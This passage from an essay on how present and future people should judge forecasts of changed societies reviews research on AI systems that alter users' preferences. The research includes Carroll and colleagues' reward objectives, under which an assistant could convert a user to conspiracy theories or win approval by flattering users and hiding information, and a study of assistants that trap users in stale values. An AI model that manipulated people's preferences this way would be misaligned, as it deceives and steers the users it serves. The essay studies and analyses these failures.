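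Armstrong therefore recommends searching less hard. People could decide in advance what would be good enough and accept a random future that meets the standard, or the first one they find. In the example, if 5% of ordinary futures look good enough, the first acceptable future will be a siren only about 2% of the time, and its average true value will be about 0.4. People could also limit the search to futures that would result from a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures, and there may be no siren among them if nobody chose the options because they would impress people.

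These remedies work only if sirens are rare among the futures people find acceptable. Armstrong has a reason to think they are, since a world that conceals suffering must have both everything that makes it attractive and a means of concealment. But the right amount of searching depends on the number of possible worlds, which nobody can count.

How much this matters to a panel depends on where its forecast came from. If planners chose a policy for other reasons and then predicted its results, nobody selected the forecast for its appeal. A company that generates a million forecasts and shows the panel the one that did best with test audiences has selected for appeal. Submitting one forecast after another until the panel approves one is a milder form of selection. The panel in the first numerical example approved 10% of bad futures. If its errors were independent, a sponsor with only bad futures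 to offer would have a 27% chance of winning approval within three attempts and an 88% chance within twenty.

The surveys suggest that a search for the futures people approve of most would probably find ones with warm and honest inhabitants, healthy forests, a great deal of freedom and no hunger. These are all good things, but a future could have every one of them and still be bad. The more closely designers fit a forecast to what evaluators look for, the less evaluators can infer from its attractive features about the rest of that future.

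### What familiarity contributes

The panel recoiled from merged friends and group households, so familiarity might help a bad future win approval by making it look better than it is. But evaluators might also miss a flaw for some other reason, such as not caring about digital minds. Familiarity would then not cause the mistake, but would give them no reason to be suspicious.

Suppose familiarity does affect the apparent value directly, adding one point to a familiar future and taking one point from a strange one. The panel approves anything that seems to be worth more than one point, and its other errors have a standard deviation of one point. These are its chances of approving a good future worth 2 points and a bad one worth −1:

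| | Strange | Neither | Familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good future** | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| **Bad future** | 0.1% | 2% | 16% |

A single bias would then lead people to reject good futures that seem strange and accept bad ones that seem familiar. The experiments with acupuncture and paintings make this plausible, but participants in them judged only single items. The studies of described societies did not vary how familiar a harmful practice was while keeping the harm the same.

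An experiment with farm animals could test whether familiarity leads people to approve of a bad future. One group would read a forecast in which people still keep billions of pigs in small pens. Another group would read the same forecast, but with a newly bred animal that is just as intelligent as a pig and just as miserable in the pens. If the second group rejected its forecast much more often, familiarity with pig farming would explain some of the first group's approval. If both groups approved equally often, they would probably be giving little weight to animal suffering of any kind.

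Karnofsky's most conservative utopia shows how a flaw can remain in a described future even without such a bias. He suggests that readers list everything they consider clearly bad and imagine the present world without it. This removes only what they already recognise as bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. A reader who hasn't thought about that suffering will leave it off her list, so her utopia will contain as much of it as the present does.

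A future can also win approval without being familiar. Readers rated the high-tech city above the midpoint of the scale on average, although robots met almost every need there. More than half of Weijers's participants chose the experience machine for Boris, which would give him a life stranger than anything in common-sense utopia. A designer who wanted people to approve of a bad future could keep its customs close to ours, but making it strange and filling it with people who seem kind might work just as well.

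## Formal comparisons of earlier and later evaluators

If today's panel rejects the group households of 2300 and the people who grow up in them approve, someone has to decide whose verdict counts. AI researchers face a smaller version of this problem when a system changes the preferences of the person it serves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

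In the first example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant must disobey one of the two instructions. It might also learn that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than nagging does, and so turn her into someone who eats badly and is content. The later Alice endorses this change, though it would have horrified the earlier Alice.

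### A man who might come to like conspiracy theories

AI researchers usually describe a system's choices with a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state, the system acts, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Because there is only one reward function, the model doesn't distinguish between different evaluators.

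Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she would score a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change this state as well as the world. Let *s* be the state of the world, *a* the action and *θ* the person's cognitive state. The model then has two main parts:

- a transition function *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the person to *θ*′
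- a reward function *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each *θ*, the score that the person would give this step if she were in state *θ*

The value of a policy *π* according to *θ* is EU<sub>*θ*</sub>(*π*), the expected total of the scores that *θ* assigns to the steps. The same *θ* scores every step, including those at which the person is in some other state. Alice on her diet can therefore have an opinion about what the assistant should do on days when she craves chips.

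A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy has the highest EU<sub>*θ*</sub> for every *θ* that the person might reach. If one policy does, her possible selves agree on what the system should do, so it doesn't matter which of them judges.

The main example is Bob. Each day, a system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. A day of conspiracy theories makes him a believer by the next day, and a day of nothing returns him to his natural state, which is also where he starts. His two selves score the days like this:

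| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural Bob** | 10 | −100 |
| **Influenced Bob** | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he somehow became a believer. Influenced Bob wants it always, even on days when he has stopped believing. The case is therefore normatively ambiguous. Over ten days, the better policy depends on who keeps the score:

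| Who scores | Ten days of nothing | Ten days of conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob as he was at the start** | 100 | −1,000 |
| **Bob as he is at the end** | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Bob as he is on each day** | 100 | 800 |

If the final Bob scores all ten days, the policy determines which Bob does the scoring. After ten days in which the policy does nothing, he is still natural Bob and awards 100 points, whereas after ten days of conspiracy theories he is influenced Bob and awards 1,000. If each day's Bob scores his own day instead, the conspiracy theories lose 100 points on the first day and earn 100 on each of the other nine. Under this scoring, doing nothing scores higher over one or two days, and the conspiracy theories score higher over three or more.

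### Two generations in place of one man

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe a society, with a group's combined preferences replacing one person's, but they leave this for later work. To apply it to group households, suppose that people who grew up in families score like natural Bob, giving 10 points to a generation that lives in families and −100 to one that lives in group households, and that people who grew up in group households score like influenced Bob.

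If only the deciding generation's scores count, families stay. If the last generation scores the whole of history, it approves of whichever arrangement it grew up with, but a generation raised in group households gives the higher total. If each generation scores its own lifetime, the totals over two generations are 20 for families and 0 for group households, because the generation that lives through the change loses 100 and the next one gains 100. With a third generation, the totals are 30 and 100, which favor group households.

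When people score only their own lifetimes, today's panel also has no say in how 2300 is judged. If the change comes after the panellists have died, the −100 falls in a later generation's score, and the panellists contribute the same 10 points whichever future occurs.

This version leaves out at least two differences between Bob and successive generations. Bob suffers the bad first day but also enjoys the good days that follow. When a generation suffers for its grandchildren's benefit, the people who lose are not the people who gain, and many would say that one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. Bob has also held both views, whereas people raised in group households have held only one.

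The choice also affects who exists. Bob exists whatever the system does, but a society that abandons families will have different children from one that keeps them. Counting every possible evaluator's opinion would therefore mean including people who will never be born. Members of the same generation can also disagree. The panel split nine to three, so any single score for "the present" depends on how we combine their judgments.

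Finally, Bob's system has the option of not acting. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how a person would have changed if the system had never acted, and they accept that this baseline can be hard to determine. It is even harder to determine for a generation, because parents shape their children's values whatever they do.

### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when a person's preferences change:

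| Objective | Who judges | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | Each moment's self scores that moment | That self is the one living through it | Favours turning people into selves that give higher scores |
| **Final reward** | The last self scores everything | People often judge better in hindsight | Lets the system create a judge who approves |
| **Initial reward** | The first self scores everything | The system seems to gain nothing by changing her | Locks in early values, and may still change her |
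| **Natural shifts reward** | The selves she would have become without the system | Leaves room for ordinary growth | Gives up on helping her grow further, and may still change her |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | Each moment's self, but the system may not alter how she changes | Rules out influence | Often permits little except inaction |
| **Myopic reward** | The present self scores only the next step | The system can't plan to win over a later judge | Ignores delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
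| **Privileged reward** | One chosen self, perhaps an idealised one | Some values may be the correct ones | Someone has to choose, and the system may still lead her away from that self |
| **Unanimous improvement** | Every possible self compares the result with inaction | No self ends up worse off | Often only inaction qualifies |

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal is an example of a privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues devised the constrained objective and the table's last one, which they call ParetoUD. The other objectives resemble methods that people already use or have proposed, but only under simplifying assumptions.

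Real-time reward can favor changing people, even though it sounds fair because everyone judges her own life. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about cases with two possible selves and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the changed self's long-run average score is higher than the best average available without the change, then over a long enough period every highest-scoring policy changes the person, because the gain continues indefinitely and eventually exceeds any one-time loss from the change. Applied to generations, this means that if such a future lasts long enough, no finite amount of horror in the generation that goes through the change can outweigh the later gains.

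Scoring by real-time reward can favor a course of action that both selves consider worse. In another of their examples, a person's original self gives 5 points to each day of inaction and 0 to each day of influence. Her changed self gives 25 and 20. Both selves think inaction is better by 5 points a day, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. Yet over ten days, inaction earns 50 points, while influencing her for nine days and then stopping earns 185. Influence raises the total because it produces the changed self, who gives more points to both options. A society could raise its score in the same way by bringing up children who are easily pleased.

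Initial reward seems to avoid this problem, because the system has no reason to produce a more generous judge if only the original self's scores count. But if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him. If he recovers by chance and wants them to stop, the system will ignore this and convert him again. Relearning his preferences every year may not help, because the system will have kept him a believer and he will ask for more. The same applies to a society that consults each new generation after raising it to agree with the last.

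An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also change a person in ways she comes to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can push him into it. Once he is a poet, he loathes the life and scores it at −10 a day, but the assistant still goes by his original ambition, so it keeps pushing. A founding generation could similarly commit its descendants to a heroic project that they would find miserable.

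Final reward gives the system more freedom to manipulate people than any other objective in the table. It favours converting Bob even if there is only one day, because the converted Bob awards 100 points in retrospect and the natural Bob awards only 10. For Derek, the best policy is to push him to be a poet until the last step and then stop. Derek is then ambitious when he looks back, and he approves of all the days of poetry that he hated at the time.

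Carroll and colleagues think a common way of training chatbots resembles final reward. People compare finished answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind they prefer. Because people judge after reading, a model can score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A government that judged its education policy only by asking graduates would have much the same incentive to influence their opinions.

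Shortening the system's planning period is not a general solution. A system that considers only the next step can't carry out a long campaign to convert anyone, but it may still recommend clickbait, which gets clicks now and loses the user's trust later. Planning over a longer period would account for that loss of trust, but would also make slow campaigns of influence possible and worthwhile.

The unanimous objective has two conditions. First, every possible self must think the policy at least as good as inaction, so that EU<sub>*θ*</sub>(*π*) ≥ EU<sub>*θ*</sub>(inaction) for every *θ*. Second, among the policies that meet this condition, the system must pick one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. The objective still allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree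 about which career is better, but both of them, and Taylor now, think staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore persuade Taylor to take up either career.

Bob's system may do nothing, since natural Bob vetoes any conspiracy theories. In general, the more selves a person could become, the harder it is to satisfy them all. If each possible evaluator independently has a 90% chance of accepting some change, ten evaluators will all accept it 35% of the time, and fifty will do so about 0.5% of the time. The selves of one person, or the members of one society, would agree more often than that, but a single fanatic among them could block everything. Over several centuries, somebody might come to hold almost any set of values.

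The objective also builds in a preference for the status quo, whether or not any evaluator is biased, because it treats inaction as the outcome that needs no justification. Even if 49 of 50 evaluators think inaction is a disaster, the fiftieth can keep it in place. Carroll and colleagues say that when nothing but inaction passes, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice about a chatbot, but a generation can't avoid influencing its descendants' values.

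### Whether a changed answer is a changed value

In this model, each self has definite scores, which someone has to learn from people's answers. Carroll and colleagues accept that present methods will also pick up biases, hunger and passing moods. An apparent difference between an earlier and a later evaluator may therefore only reflect the same person's mood on different days.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their answers to the same moral question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 choices each, about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the pairs appeared twice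 in every session, with the patients and facts reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight facts. At the 20% rate, two of a person's answers to the same question would differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), assuming her lapses are independent.

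Keswani and colleagues argue that people's inconsistency is more than random noise, because people were less consistent when they found a pair difficult, when they weighed more facts, and perhaps when they took longer to decide. But people with fixed values whose choices are partly random would also be less consistent on difficult pairs. The researchers measure difficulty with the same kind of formula that Underwood and colleagues use to rank answers. According to this formula, a person who scores one patient 3 points above the other picks that patient 95% of the time. If the gap is half a point, she picks the higher-scoring patient only 62% of the time, even though her values haven't changed.

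Comparing sessions at different intervals gives a better test of whether answers vary only by chance. If they do, a person's answers should differ no more between sessions a week apart than between sessions two days apart. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. Agreement between the predictions fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. So something besides chance was probably changing, though it could have been boredom with the task.

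The participants also changed in different ways. Those who gave consistent answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and started simplifying. Another 153 people kept shifting the weight they gave to different facts, and both their answers and the models fitted to their choices were unstable. When a model was trained on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone whether someone has reconsidered or is merely inconsistent, and need to ask people for their reasons.

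These were laypeople making imaginary decisions over about a week, so the figures are weak evidence of how values change over a lifetime, let alone over centuries. But they suggest an easy check on a panel. If the twelve members voted on 2300 again a week later, without discussing it, the number who switched would give some idea of how firm the nine-to-three result was.

### Assistants that keep people as they were

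*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind study by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), models a whole population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a space with many dimensions. A second point represents the values that would serve her best in current social conditions, and it moves as those conditions change. Her values move towards this second point as she learns from experience. They also move towards the average values of the people she knows, and towards her assistant's picture of her values, which is always a little out of date. In addition, they drift somewhat at random.

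Without the neighbours and the wandering, the model has two equations. Let *V* be the person's values, *M* the assistant's picture of them and *E* the values that suit current conditions:

- change in *V* = *w*(*E* − *V*) + *α*(*M* − *V*)
- change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

Here *w* is how fast the person learns from experience, *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its picture, and *α* is how strongly it pulls her towards that picture. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but note that it could also be seen as a kind of influence.

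Suppose conditions move a distance *v* at every step. Once things settle down, *V* and *M* move at that speed too, each some way behind. For *M* to move at speed *v*, it must trail *V* by *v*/*λ*. The assistant therefore drags the person back by *αv*/*λ* per step, and to keep up she must learn fast enough to make good this loss as well as the movement in conditions. If she trails *E* by a distance *L*, then *wL* = *v* + *αv*/*λ*, so

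*L* = *v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*).

With the paper's usual settings of *w* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.1, a person without an assistant's pull lags behind conditions by 20 steps' worth of change. A pull of strength *α* = 0.1 increases the lag to 40 steps, and *α* = 0.5 increases it to 120. The paper's main theorem is that total error always rises with *α*, so even a slight constant pull does some harm.

People in this model don't notice the problem, because their trust depends on how closely the assistant's picture of their values matches those values. The gap between the two is *v*/*λ*, however strong the pull is. A person's values and the assistant's picture of them can both fall far behind conditions while she still thinks the assistant understands her perfectly. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

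They also simulate sudden changes in conditions and describe strongly influenced populations as locked in to obsolete values. Their equations imply a long delay rather than a permanent state. If conditions stop changing, the assistant's picture catches up with the person, its pull disappears, and she reaches *E*. With the settings above, the equations imply that her remaining distance from *E* eventually halves about every 14 steps without the pull, every 32 steps when *α* is 0.1 and every 89 when it is 0.5. One of their simulations ends 120 steps after the shock, when the strongly influenced population would still be well behind. This delay is weaker than lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, since nothing prevents these people from eventually adopting new values.

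The delay is more serious if people's values also affect social conditions. In an extended version of the model, institutions move partly towards what people already value, at a rate *κ*, which slows social change to a fraction 1/(1 + (*κ*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)) of the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With *κ* = 0.05, social change runs at half that speed without the assistants' pull (*α* = 0), a third when *α* is 0.1, and a seventh when *α* is 0.5.

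Whether any of this is bad depends on whether *E* is the right place to be, which the model assumes. Tomašev and colleagues say that they don't distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that attachment to older values might protect people if, for example, respect for human rights were eroding. If conditions rewarded cruelty, the person 120 steps behind would be better than her neighbours, but her lag would still count as error under the theorem. Their suggested remedy, an assistant that relaxes its pull when its user falls behind, has the same limitation because the assistant would need some way to estimate *E*.

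They also keep the same people throughout each simulation, so nobody dies and no child grows up with different values. They accept that the results apply only within a generation. For a panel judging 2300, the model is a warning about a world where assistants learn from today's people and keep pulling them back towards their old views, but it doesn't compare two generations' judgments.

### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

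Some of these results are firm. A system that serves only a person's original values can still change her, and may make her miserable. Designers who ignore the fact that preferences change still choose, without meaning to, which of a person's selves judges the outcome. Carroll and colleagues also show that, once someone has chosen a rule for combining the scores of different selves, a model with a single fixed reward function can represent it. Writing one reward function for the whole of a changing life therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose the rule first.

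Suppose we compromise between Bob's two selves by scoring his ten days with a weighted average of their ratings. Natural Bob gives ten days of nothing 100 points and ten days of conspiracy theories −1,000, while influenced Bob gives them −1,000 and 1,000. Doing nothing then scores higher if natural Bob's weight is above about 65%. The calculation can't establish whether he deserves that much weight, and philosophers have argued both for prioritizing present values and for prioritizing future ones.

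A weighted average also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs. If it doesn't, the totals are meaningless, and if the Bobs know how we will use their scores, they have a reason to exaggerate. In the version where each day's Bob scores his own day, natural Bob could block his conversion by scoring the first day at −1,000 instead of −100. Influenced Bob could reverse this by claiming 200 a day instead of 100, and both could keep inflating their scores indefinitely. Between generations, only the living can exaggerate, so a panel today could declare group households infinitely bad without anyone from 2300 being able to respond.

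In Carroll and colleagues' most telling example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Once she has exercised, energetic Diana gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, even for days when she is tired. Bob's numbers are the same, and the actions change him in the same way. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. The unanimous objective, for instance, leaves Bob alone, so it also leaves Diana alone.

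One could object that the model is incomplete. Conspiracy theories work by deceiving people and exercise doesn't, so a better model would record how each change came about. Carroll and colleagues reply that in practice nobody can list everything that matters and get people to score it accurately. A fuller model would also need someone to decide which ways of changing a person are legitimate. The people of 2300 could give the same scores whether they came to prefer group households after trying many arrangements and arguing about them for a century, or because a ruler found that children raised that way were easier to govern.

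## Arguments over whether present or future people should decide

Each of the eight formal objectives specifies a judge, but there is no mathematical reason to follow one judge over another. Philosophers have argued variously for following the panel that reads the forecast, following the people who will live in 2300, consulting both, or asking how the change came about.

### Acting on the values we have

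In 1972 the philosopher Martin Golding argued that people have a claim on us only if they belong to our moral community. People in the distant future belong to it to the extent that they share our idea of a good life. We know roughly what our grandchildren will want, so we can owe them clean water and decent schools. The further in the future people live, the less we know about how they will live and what they will care about, and the less we owe them. As an example of someone who might fall outside the community, Golding described a man manufactured to order who keeps his finger on a button that stimulates the pleasure centres of his brain.

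On this view, the nine panellists who recoiled from merging may not owe it to the merged people of 2300 to help bring their world about. De-Shalit (1998), in *Future generations, obligations to*, thinks the most plausible approach may be a related one, which bases obligations on a sense of community that extends into the future.

Golding suggested that if we have any obligation to very distant generations, it may be an obligation not to plan for them. His argument may therefore excuse a present-day panel from building a world it would hate, but it doesn't entitle the panel to decide the values of everyone who comes later.

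A more general argument is that present people can act only on values they hold. A panellist who votes the way she thinks people in 2300 would want is acting on her own belief that she should defer to them. This is true, but it doesn't show that she should vote for whichever future she likes best, since a mother also acts on her own values when she lets her daughter choose a career the mother dislikes.

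Donald Hubin complained in *Justice and Future Generations* that Golding's account leads to an odd and undesirable kind of relativism, though he did not pursue the point. Presumably he meant that two societies with different ideals would owe different things to the same descendants. For example, if the Romans thought a good life required slaves and victory in war, then by Golding's reasoning they owed us very little. If they had also had enough power to act on those values, they would have kept both slavery and war.

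The AI researcher Nate Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, uses the example of the Romans to argue that it would be tragic for any modern society to lock in its values. He thinks a small group may have to stop AI from destroying humanity. He argues that this group should remove the danger and then leave the larger decisions to some process that allows for moral growth. He thinks even a binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future would be a bad use of that power. By the same reasoning, a panel should not decide the future in a single, final vote, however well it represents the public.

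Soares wants the future to be "great on its own terms". One reader asked what this could mean, since a future can't care about anything. A second reader answered that the present is good on its own terms, and not on Roman terms, because the Romans couldn't lock theirs in. The first reader objected that there are many procedures for letting values develop, most of them terrible, and that anyone who picks a good one relies on their own values to do so. He didn't think this was a problem, as long as people admitted it. The second reader expected people to agree, after reflection, on questions such as whether slavery is wrong. He thought most of the remaining differences would be like preferring chocolate to vanilla ice cream, where people can live differently.

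The first reader seems right that no procedure is neutral, which gives defenders of present authority a good reply to the Roman example. A Roman who valued truth or self-improvement could have acted on those Roman values by leaving room for later Romans to revise their morals, but one who cared only about glory would have had no reason to. Present authority is therefore much safer when the people who hold it have views about how values should change. A panel of such people might judge a world by whether later generations could still alter it, even if that meant approving one the panel found repellent or rejecting a pleasant one.

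### Letting the inhabitants judge

The people of 2300 will know what group households are like and will suffer if those households are bad, while the panellists will be dead by then. The people of 2300 will also probably far outnumber the panellists. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that even a worldwide democratic process, if it took place within one generation, would involve only a tiny fraction of the people whose lives it affected.

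However, the inhabitants' approval may be an adaptive preference. Someone who is frustrated by wanting a thing she can't have may stop wanting it, without noticing or intending the change, and so feel better. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by Jon Elster, gives the best-known account of these preferences and is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster did not think that every change in preference was suspect. A person may deliberately train herself to enjoy what she has, or may try two ways of living and learn that she prefers one.

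He suggested signs for telling these apart. If a woman has only adapted to life in a village, her wish to live in the city may return once she can move there, but it probably won't if she has lived in both and learned that she prefers the village. Having a real alternative also matters, because someone who could easily leave doesn't prefer the village just because she has no choice.

An accurate forecast could include evidence of this kind. If the law in 2300 forbids couples to raise children by themselves, we can learn little from the contentment of people in group households. We can learn much more from it if a tenth of children live with two parents, and adults in group households know such families and could join them but rarely do. Their contentment still isn't proof, since upbringing can make an available alternative unattractive.

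In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the rulers deliberately shape people to fit their society. Workers grow embryos in bottles and treat them chemically to suit a particular caste. Nurses give lower-caste infants electric shocks when they reach for books and flowers. Recordings played at night teach children to be glad of their caste, and adults take a drug called soma when anything upsets them. There are no families, and "mother" is an obscene word. Nearly everyone approves of this society. Elster would classify their approval as the result of manipulation rather than sour grapes, because somebody else arranged it for a purpose.

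If a future counted as good whenever its inhabitants approved of it, the society in Huxley's *Brave New World* would easily qualify, because its inhabitants are conditioned to be content. This standard also gives no way to choose between two futures whose inhabitants each approve of their own.

Defenders of future authority can answer that the panellists' attachment to families also fails Elster's test, because most of them grew up in families and never had the chance to live any other way. Adapting doesn't always make people wrong, either. Dialysis patients had apparently adapted to their illness, and they knew far better than healthy people how it felt. These are good reasons to examine the origin of the inhabitants' approval before dismissing it, but Huxley's world is still a reason not to treat that approval as final.

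### Teaching the young and conditioning them

Someone who chooses a future also helps to choose the values of the people in it. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that this could be a kind of tyranny. He believed that cultures all over the world had recognised an objective moral order, which he called the Tao. He thought that each advance in humanity's power over nature gives earlier generations more power over later ones, and that one generation might eventually be able to make its descendants however it pleased. Those descendants would be the weakest people of all, even if they had wonderful machines, because their makers would already have decided how they would use the machines.

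Lewis accepted that parents and teachers have always shaped the young. But he thought they used to pass on standards they also had to obey, like old birds teaching young birds to fly. The people he called conditioners would be bound by no standards themselves and would decide which ones others should have. He compared them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. For Lewis, a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country is teaching him if he believes it, but spreading propaganda if he only finds it useful for young men to believe it.

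Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that Lewis was right about an objective moral order, but thinks Lewis said too little about what people should do if there isn't one. In that case, Lewis's argument would count against ordinary parents as well as the conditioners. A small child has no settled values for her parents to respect, so they can't avoid helping to create some.

Carlsmith also thinks that Lewis confused changing people who already exist with influencing which people come to exist. Suppose you can create either a person who loves joy or a person who cares only about paperclips. If you create the first, you haven't forcibly rewired an existing person's brain. You also haven't enslaved the person you created, even if you knew exactly what she would choose. She can think for as long as she likes and then do what she wants. Most of our influence on distant generations is of the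 second kind, because what we do affects which people will be born.

This answers the charge of brainwashing, but not other objections. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The dictator changes nobody's mind, yet he still seems like a tyrant over the future. Creators can also go wrong if the people they create are unhappy with their values, or if the creators would regret those values on reflection.

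In judging influence on people who already exist, Carlsmith considers whether they consent, understand what is happening, and can refuse, as well as how the influence works. He would be glad to hear a thought experiment meant to change his moral views, but would not let anybody adjust his brain for the same purpose. But if a Nazi is about to kill five children, he thinks it is permissible to shoot the Nazi with a dart that makes him permanently kind. He would see using the same dart very differently if the target were a peaceful neighbour who just likes stacking boxes of paperclips.

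He also does not think that people can escape responsibility by standing back, because chance, natural selection and other people will then determine what later generations value. A panel is in the same position. Whichever way it votes, it helps produce children who like whatever they grow up with. The panel can at least ask whether a future's founders raised children to be able to question how they live, which Huxley's rulers took great care to prevent.

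### Requiring both to approve

Since each group of judges has weaknesses, we might require the approval of both. This would probably exclude Huxley's world, which its inhabitants would approve of but a present panel wouldn't, as well as a world that a panel might approve of because it sounded charming but that was miserable to live in.

We can work this out for the panel from the first numerical example, which judged 20 good futures and 80 bad ones. It approved 20% of the good futures and 10% of the bad. Suppose that inhabitants approve 95% of good futures and 60% of bad ones, because many bad societies teach people to like them. Suppose also that the panel and the inhabitants make their errors independently. If we could somehow learn the inhabitants' verdicts in advance, these would be the results:

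| Who must approve | Good futures approved | Bad futures approved | Share of approved futures that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inhabitants only** | 19 | 48 | 28% |
| **Panel only** | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| **Both** | 3.8 | 4.8 | 44% |

Approval from both the present-day panel and future people is better evidence that a future is good than approval from either group alone. But requiring both approvals excludes more than 16 of the 20 good futures, nearly all because the panel rejects them.

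History suggests that requiring the approval of both present and future people could be very harmful. Under such a rule, the disapproval of Americans in 1958 would have blocked interracial marriage, however many Americans approved of it in 2021. The people of 1996 could have blocked same-sex marriage, Franklin's contemporaries could have stopped women from holding office, and the ancient Greeks in Arbital's example could have preserved glorious death in combat.

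Like the unanimous objective, the joint rule favours the status quo. The people of 2021 would not have approved of a country where interracial marriage was rare and widely condemned, but that country would not have needed their approval to continue. The joint rule therefore gives present people their usual veto and adds another requirement.

We could instead limit the earlier generation's veto to grave harms, such as mass killing, but many people in 1958 would have called interracial marriage a grave harm. Counting only harms that both generations recognise would remove the veto over interracial marriage, because people in 2021 saw no harm in it. It would also remove most of the veto over Huxley's world, whose inhabitants see nothing wrong with shocking infants or abolishing mothers. To stop worlds like Huxley's, the rule has to let one generation's judgment override the other's, so we would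 still have to decide which generation's judgment should prevail.

### Judging each step

Each generation could judge only the next one, whose members it will meet and whose lives it will partly understand. That way, nobody would have to judge a completely alien world, as people today would if they judged the world of 2300.

But approval doesn't carry over from one step to the next. Suppose that people other than the parents now provide 20% of a child's care, and that this share rises by 8 percentage points each generation. After ten generations, or about 270 years, it reaches 100% and families in our sense no longer exist. Suppose also that each generation approves of any share within 25 points of its own and condemns anything further away.

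| Generation | Care from people other than parents | Verdict of the previous generation | Verdict of the first generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 28% | Approves | Approves |
| **3** | 44% | Approves | Approves |
| **4** | 52% | Approves | Condemns |
| **7** | 76% | Approves | Condemns |
| **10** | 100% | Approves | Condemns |

Each generation approves of its neighbours, but the first condemns every generation from the fourth on. The last generation also condemns the first, because the gap between them is the same in both directions.

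The neighbour rule in this example limits how fast a society changes but not where it ends up. With the largest steps allowed, families could disappear in four generations. If people also needed the approval of their grandparents' and great-grandparents' generations, that would take at least ten generations. The delay would give people more time to notice problems before the next change.

Requiring each generation to regard the next as better than itself doesn't solve the problem. People raised in families might prefer communes, those raised in communes might prefer state nurseries, and those raised in state nurseries might prefer families. After three changes, society would be back where it began, even though people at the time had welcomed each change as an improvement.

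Judging the path therefore takes more than counting approvals. Human values are malleable, and in her essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in them. Nothing has gone wrong when someone works at learning to love classical music, unlike when a recruit comes to share the values of a cult that has cut her off from her friends. Ammann tentatively bases legitimacy on whether people direct the change themselves. Roughly, a change is illegitimate if the process that produced it weakened a person's ability to examine, resist or redirect such changes. She warns that AI systems could cause illegitimate changes and could also prevent legitimate ones by holding people to the values they already have.

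A panellist who thinks legitimacy matters could approve group households that people adopted after a century of argument and reject identical ones that a ruler imposed. To tell the two cases apart, she would need a forecast that described the intervening centuries.

The main difficulty is that ideas of legitimacy change too. A father who arranged his daughter's marriage in 1700 might have thought it illegitimate for her to pick up her values from novels. People in 2300 might be outraged that we leave each child's moral education to two untrained adults. Even if the first generation in the chain starts with good rules for changing values, later generations can gradually revise those rules too.

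Defenders of this approach can reply that rules about process are easier to agree on than opinions about how to live. People who disagree about families may still agree that nobody should settle the question by force or by hiding evidence. If a legitimate process produces something bad, people can also still notice and undo it. That seems to be its greatest advantage over the other positions, though only if the damage is reversible. The process could also fail beings who have no part in it, such as digital workers whose makers designed them to be content.

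### Earlier and later selves

Individuals face a smaller version of this problem whenever a choice will change what they want. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers, for example, people choosing between careers that would give them different values. He proposes that a person should evaluate her options by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. He does not think everyone must use the same weights.

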